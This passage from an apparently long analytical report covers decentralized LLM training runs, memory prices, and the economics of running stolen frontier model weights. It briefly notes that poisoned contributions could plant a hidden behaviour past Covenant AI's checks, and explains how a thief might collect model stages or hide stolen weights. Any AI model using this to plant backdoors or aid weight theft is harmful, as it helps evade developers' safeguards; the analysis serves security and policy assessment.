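MMLU's questions have four options, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B is about as good as the model Meta released in 2023, though it was trained on barely half as many tokens. This is an achievement, but Covenant AI had better-filtered web text than Meta did in 2023, and the developers attribute the differences in scores mainly to data and training recipes. Covenant-72B is also a long way from the frontier. Beam's pretraining took seven times as many operations as Covenant-72B's, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 1,000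 times as many.

The evidence on Pluralis-8B's quality is a comparison of its prediction error with that of a reference model that Avraham and colleagues trained in a datacenter. The reference model's error was slightly lower. It had the same compressed layers and partial averaging, and its training stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression reduced quality.

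### Participants who leave, lag or cheat

During the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each new machine downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was out of date by the time the download finished. For the next 400 steps it only received averages, and for another 100 it processed text but its results weren't counted. A step took about 49 seconds, so a new machine took nearly seven hours to become useful. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the model's error jumped and took a few thousand steps to recover. In smaller tests, training got worse once fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each averaging round.

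Covenant AI always had more participants than it needed. In an average round, about 24 submitted changes and it selected 17 of them. But fewer took part than it had planned for, and it had to extend the training schedule.

Unequal speeds are easier to handle. Pluralis's coordinating programs sent more text to faster machines, and training worked despite a tenfold difference in speed. But text moves through the chain only as fast as the slowest stage, so Pluralis kept more machines than necessary in the middle stages, where the GPUs were busy less than half the time. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and incompatible software among the other obstacles in networks that no single operator controls.

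Strangers may also send useless or harmful changes. Covenant AI's system applies a participant's change to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve on a small sample of text. It also checks whether the change helps more on the text it assigned to that participant than on other text, which catches people who copy someone else's work. It scales down unusually large changes so that nobody can dominate the average. These checks catch laziness and crude sabotage, but a change that improved ordinary predictions and also planted a hidden behaviour would probably pass.

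Pluralis controlled the process more tightly. A central service checked that each machine was running unmodified software and gave it a signed credential, and only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

As in Beam's run, most of the chips in reinforcement learning only generate attempts at tasks. They need little from the other chips except new weights, which they can download while they work. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, which any connection can send quickly. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the chips generate attempts with weights that are often two to five updates old, and the training still works.

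Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 in 2025, starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. More than 800 machines of mixed types generated attempts, using four times as much compute in total as the machines that did the training. The company also discarded groups in which every attempt scored the same, since the model can learn nothing from them, and this shifted even more of the work to the generating machines.

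Each of those machines had to hold the model, which is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and takes about nine minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. Kimi K3 takes three and a half hours to download at that speed, and no home computer has enough fast memory to hold it. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

### How far it could scale

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralized training runs grew 600,000-fold from 2020 to late 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and expects decentralized training to stay behind for the rest of the decade.

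According to the same analysis, bandwidth is not the main limit. INTELLECT-1 reduced communication only by exchanging data infrequently and rounding it to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times as large, which would take about 64 times the compute because larger models need proportionally more training text. Communicating while computing would allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a little under half of what Llama 3.1 405B took.

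Gathering enough machines is harder. Covenant AI's network, the largest active one that Epoch AI found, was about 300 times slower than a frontier datacenter. Epoch AI used two other networks to estimate an upper limit. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has cost about $30 billion to build, which would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI datacenter and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth could last another three to six years.

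Those last two figures are inconsistent. At 20-fold a year, growth by a factor of 50 takes 16 months and by a factor of 5,000 less than three years. The comparisons are also loose. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate pieces and hardly had to communicate, and Bitcoin's machines can only mine and belong to people who earn money from them.

The runs since then suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used about 1.6 times the compute of Consilience. A 20-fold rise would have meant about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Pluralis-8B was much smaller than either, partly by choice. The company turned away two thirds of the 612 computers that tried to join, mostly because it had capped the number of outside machines at 60. It also decided against adding machines to the slowest stage, because more copies of that stage would have drifted further apart.

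Opinions differ on what this means for regulation. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle remains, though the company has an interest in saying so. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* stresses how hard it is to pretrain a model across distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large companies that link their own sites from communities that train over the internet. Large companies are much closer to distributed training at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites, which a government could easily find.

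### Whether a thief could use volunteers

An open network is a poor choice for a thief. With DiLoCo, every participant gets a full copy of the model, as they do in reinforcement learning unless the operator splits the model between machines. Any participant could publish the stolen weights, sell them or report the theft. Participants would also need servers big enough to hold the model, and the few people who own such servers are easy to identify.

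Splitting the model among contributors, as Pluralis did, hides more of it, since no contributor has the whole model. But each contributor still has one stage's weights, and the software has to describe how those layers work. The model's original developer could join as a contributor and compare its stage with the original, because further training usually changes most weights only slightly. Half of the computers that Pluralis admitted rejoined at least once. The system assigned the stages, but someone patient could collect several by rejoining repeatedly.

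The thief would also have to explain to strangers why the model was already good. A new model starts with random weights and makes terrible predictions, whereas a stolen one would predict well from the first step. Claiming that it was an open-weight model would not work for long, because anyone could download that model and compare the two. A thief who did not care about secrecy could publish the weights, as Miqu's leaker did.

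A private network has none of these problems. A state with several computing centers could link them with DiLoCo and trust every participant. For a model like Kimi K3, the compressed changes would come to about 77 gigabytes per site, which would take ten minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. Nobody has published such a run, and none of the four models in the table uses mixture of experts, so DiLoCo might reduce quality more for a model like Kimi K3 than it did for them.

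The bigger obstacle is that each site must hold a full copy of the model during training. For Kimi K3, that takes twenty B300 servers per site, so two sites would need forty. A criminal group would need twenty servers in one place to set up even a single site, and with those it would have no reason to use the internet.

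## How fast are the barriers falling?

Nearly all the prices, speeds and model sizes given so far date from the second half of 2026. Some of the barriers have been falling for years, but others rose steeply in 2026.

### Last year's frontier on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough to run on a gaming PC match the best closed models after 6 to 12 months. It calculated the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's best gaming card at 4 bits per weight, with room for about 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models under that limit and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

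The lines were 6.3 months apart on Artificial Analysis' combined index and 7.4 months apart on GPQA Diamond. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, they were 12.4 months apart. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be nearer the top of this range.

A more recent forecast is slower. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. Osman called that estimate conservative.

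Both estimates are about new, smaller models reaching the scores of old, larger ones. The old models do not shrink, so someone who stole a closed model in 2024 still needs as much memory to run it as they did then, unless compression has improved.

### Larger models at home

When Apple launched its 512-gigabyte Mac Studio in March 2025, one machine could run a 4-bit copy of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, according to Creative Strategies. By December, four linked Macs were running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, and after July 2026 Ziskind's four Macs ran Kimi K3. The largest model run on home Macs had grown about fourfold in under a year and a half.

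Owners managed this by buying more machines and compressing the models more. A 4-bit R1 takes up about 360 gigabytes. Ziskind's copy of Kimi K3 took up 817 gigabytes, only 2.3 times as much for four times the parameters, because it averaged 2.3 bits per weight. Further compression would gain little, because Moonshot AI already publishes Kimi K3 at 4 bits and quality tends to drop sharply at 2.

Software still has more to give. RDMA, the faster way of moving data over Thunderbolt cables, raised Kimi K2 from 5 to 25 tokens per second on four Macs. That model uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, and each Mac reads 819 gigabytes per second:

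4 × 819 GB/s ÷ 16 GB ≈ 205 tokens per second

The Macs generate 25 tokens per second, about an eighth of that ceiling. Better software could close some of the gap, but removing the old network delay is a one-time gain.

Datacenters are also improving. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Part of that gain comes from software, and part probably from newer chips with more memory and faster links.

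### Larger models and dearer memory

Models are growing again after the shrinkage Erdil described in 2024. The largest open-weight models went from 671 billion parameters in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) to 1 trillion that July (Kimi K2), 1.6 trillion in April 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 2.8 trillion in July 2026 (Kimi K3), growing about 2.6-fold a year. But Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in December 2026, is smaller, with 1.1 trillion.

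This growth may have a limit. Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, but at about $3,000 per million output tokens, close to the cost of hiring a person. Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer would beat it. A 10-trillion-parameter model stored the way Moonshot AI stores Kimi K3 would take up about 5.6 terabytes and fit in three B300 servers.

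Memory has become much more expensive. The contract prices that large buyers pay for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). This Chinese financial news report gives a forecast of another 20% rise in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a lower forecast of 10% to 15%, from the market research firm TrendForce. Under either forecast, memory will cost close to three times as much at the end of 2026 as it did in March.

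TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM makers' revenue, as measured by another firm, Counterpoint, was 4.7 times as high in the third quarter as a year before, on shipments only about 4% larger. That implies an average price 4.5 times as high, though some of the increase may come from selling more of the expensive stacked memory that datacenter chips use.

This has affected buyers of desktop computers. Apple discontinued the 512-gigabyte Mac Studios that Ziskind used, then brought that amount of memory back on 28 October with its newer M5 Ultra chip. The cheapest such machine costs $22,299, including $15,500 for the memory upgrade, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that the upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the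 same upgrade did in 2025. Two 256-gigabyte machines now cost $701 less than one 512-gigabyte machine, according to Udinmwen's *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model* (2026).

The four Macs that Creative Strategies used in December 2025 had 1.5 terabytes of memory in total and cost about $39,600. The same amount of memory in M5 Ultra machines costs about $66,200. These are faster, but a thief who mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights pays about two thirds more.

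The DRAM shortage is likely to ease slowly. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters. TrendForce expects prices to keep rising through the first half of 2027 and perhaps level off in the second half.

Disks may get cheaper sooner. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices for flash memory, which solid-state disks use, to start falling in the second quarter of 2027. This would help people who stream experts from disk only if they run several disks at once, because they are limited by disk speed rather than space. Four disks as fast as the one in Bambini's laptop could together deliver the 17 gigabytes of experts for each Kimi K3 token about three times a second.

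### Cheaper abilities, dearer frontier models

| Trend | Earlier | Latest | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest open-weight model | 671 billion parameters, January 2025 | 2.8 trillion, July 2026 | × 2.6 |
| Largest model on home Macs | 671 billion on one Mac, March 2025 | 2.8 trillion on four, summer 2026 | about × 3 |
| Memory in Mac Studios | $26 per gigabyte, December 2025 | $43 per gigabyte, October 2026 | × 1.8 |
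| DRAM contract price | 1 in March 2026 | about 2.8 to 3 in December 2026 | nearly tripled in nine months |

Multiplying the growth in size by the growth in price gives the cost of keeping the largest open model in a home cluster's memory:

2.6 × 1.8 ≈ 4.7 times as much money each year

Over the same period, the cost of getting AI to do a given task has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score, in subjects such as mathematics and software engineering, drops 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes this to better hardware, better methods and economic forces.

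These results are compatible because the falling price is for a fixed level of ability, while the rising cost is for whichever model is largest at the time. Buyers can switch each year to the cheapest model that reaches that level, usually a new and smaller one. The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern in the market. Once an open model can do a task, the task becomes very cheap, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable.

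A thief is worse off than either trend suggests, because they have only one particular set of weights. Those weights don't get smaller when newer models match their ability at a lower price, and they don't improve as the frontier advances. The cost of running them depends on the prices of memory and chips, which both rose in 2026. The four 512-gigabyte Macs that hold Ziskind's copy of Kimi K3 cost $64,000 when he got them and would cost about $89,000 now.

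### When a $22,000 machine could run today's best model

Suppose a thief has the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model in early December 2026, and is willing to spend $22,299 on a computer, which today buys one with 512 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so this example uses Li's central estimate for Claude Fable 5, 3.5 trillion parameters. It also assumes that the price of the whole computer follows the price of memory.

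The fast case assumes that the model loses nothing at 2.5 bits per weight, that memory prices rise in 2027 by the low end of TrendForce's forecast, and that they then halve every year. Even that steep fall would not undo the rise of 2026. The slow case assumes that the model needs 4 bits per weight, that prices rise by the high end of the forecast, and that they then take four years to halve.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
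|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1.09 TB | 1.75 TB |
| Compared with what the money buys now | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |
| Rise in memory prices during 2027 | 8% | 31% |
| Fall in prices needed after 2027 | 2.3-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Time that takes | 1.2 years | 8.7 years |
| Weights fit from | early 2029 | 2036 |

The machine must also be fast enough. If the model uses the same share of its parameters per token as Kimi K3, about 130 billion are active. Writing 20 tokens per second would then require reading about 800 gigabytes per second from memory in the fast case and 1,300 in the slow one. DeepSeek V3.1 reached only about half of its ceiling on a single Mac, so the machine would need two to three times the memory bandwidth of the Macs that Ziskind used.

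The biggest uncertainty is the model's size. At the bottom of Li's range, about 1.2 trillion parameters, a 2.5-bit copy would take up roughly 365 gigabytes and fit in the $22,299 machine today. At the top, 11.2 trillion parameters, the fast case would be delayed until late 2030 and the slow case until the 2040s.

Someone who only wants the abilities of Claude Fable 5.2 would not have to wait for memory prices to fall. Epoch AI's estimate implies that an open model that fits on one gaming card should match Fable 5.2's scores by the second half of 2027. Osman's forecast implies a later date. Adding its 18 months to GLM-5.2's lag of about three months behind the closed models gives 21 months, or roughly September 2028. Both dates are earlier than the fast case for running the stolen weights.

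The small model would not fully replace the large one, since 40 billion parameters cannot store most of the obscure facts that 3.5 trillion can. A search tool can supply the missing facts that are on the internet.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A thief's advantage over everyone else lasts until someone publishes an equally good model for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long that takes, using an Artificial Analysis index that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

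| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

Timing therefore matters a lot for a thief. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out on 1 September would have been ahead of the free models for 64 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5 when it came out on 9 June could have stayed ahead for up to 148 days, until the same Kimi release. A month spent getting an undocumented model to run would have used up almost half of the shorter lead.

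Epoch AI's average lag of four months is close to these figures. The gap looks larger in points on its combined index of many benchmarks, where it averaged 8. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months is shorter partly because closed models improve in jumps, and an open model that scores between two of them is given the release date of the better one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at five points on 1 September, after Kimi K3's release.

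It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it fell from 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out, to between 2 and 3.5 months for the best releases of 2026. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a similar trend line and predicted that the gap would reach zero on that date. The forecast was partly a joke, and on 3 December Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin also checked 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average gap had stayed flat at just under five months.

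Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in the same way. They use data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. Open models are 4.4 months behind on this measure, but their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this is weak evidence given how Dborin's line turned out.

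Closed models have a longer lead in some of the areas where theft would be most dangerous. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at 4 to 7 months in its tests of GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in capability in April, and a thief who took one of them would have had capabilities that no open-weight model matched for months.

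But free models can already do serious damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. Criminals who need no more capability than that have little reason to steal a frontier model.

The measured gaps may understate a thief's lead because they start when a closed model is released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, a thief who takes it at once gains those three months on top of the measured gap. The lead would also last longer if Moonshot AI and the few other developers near the frontier stopped publishing their best weights.
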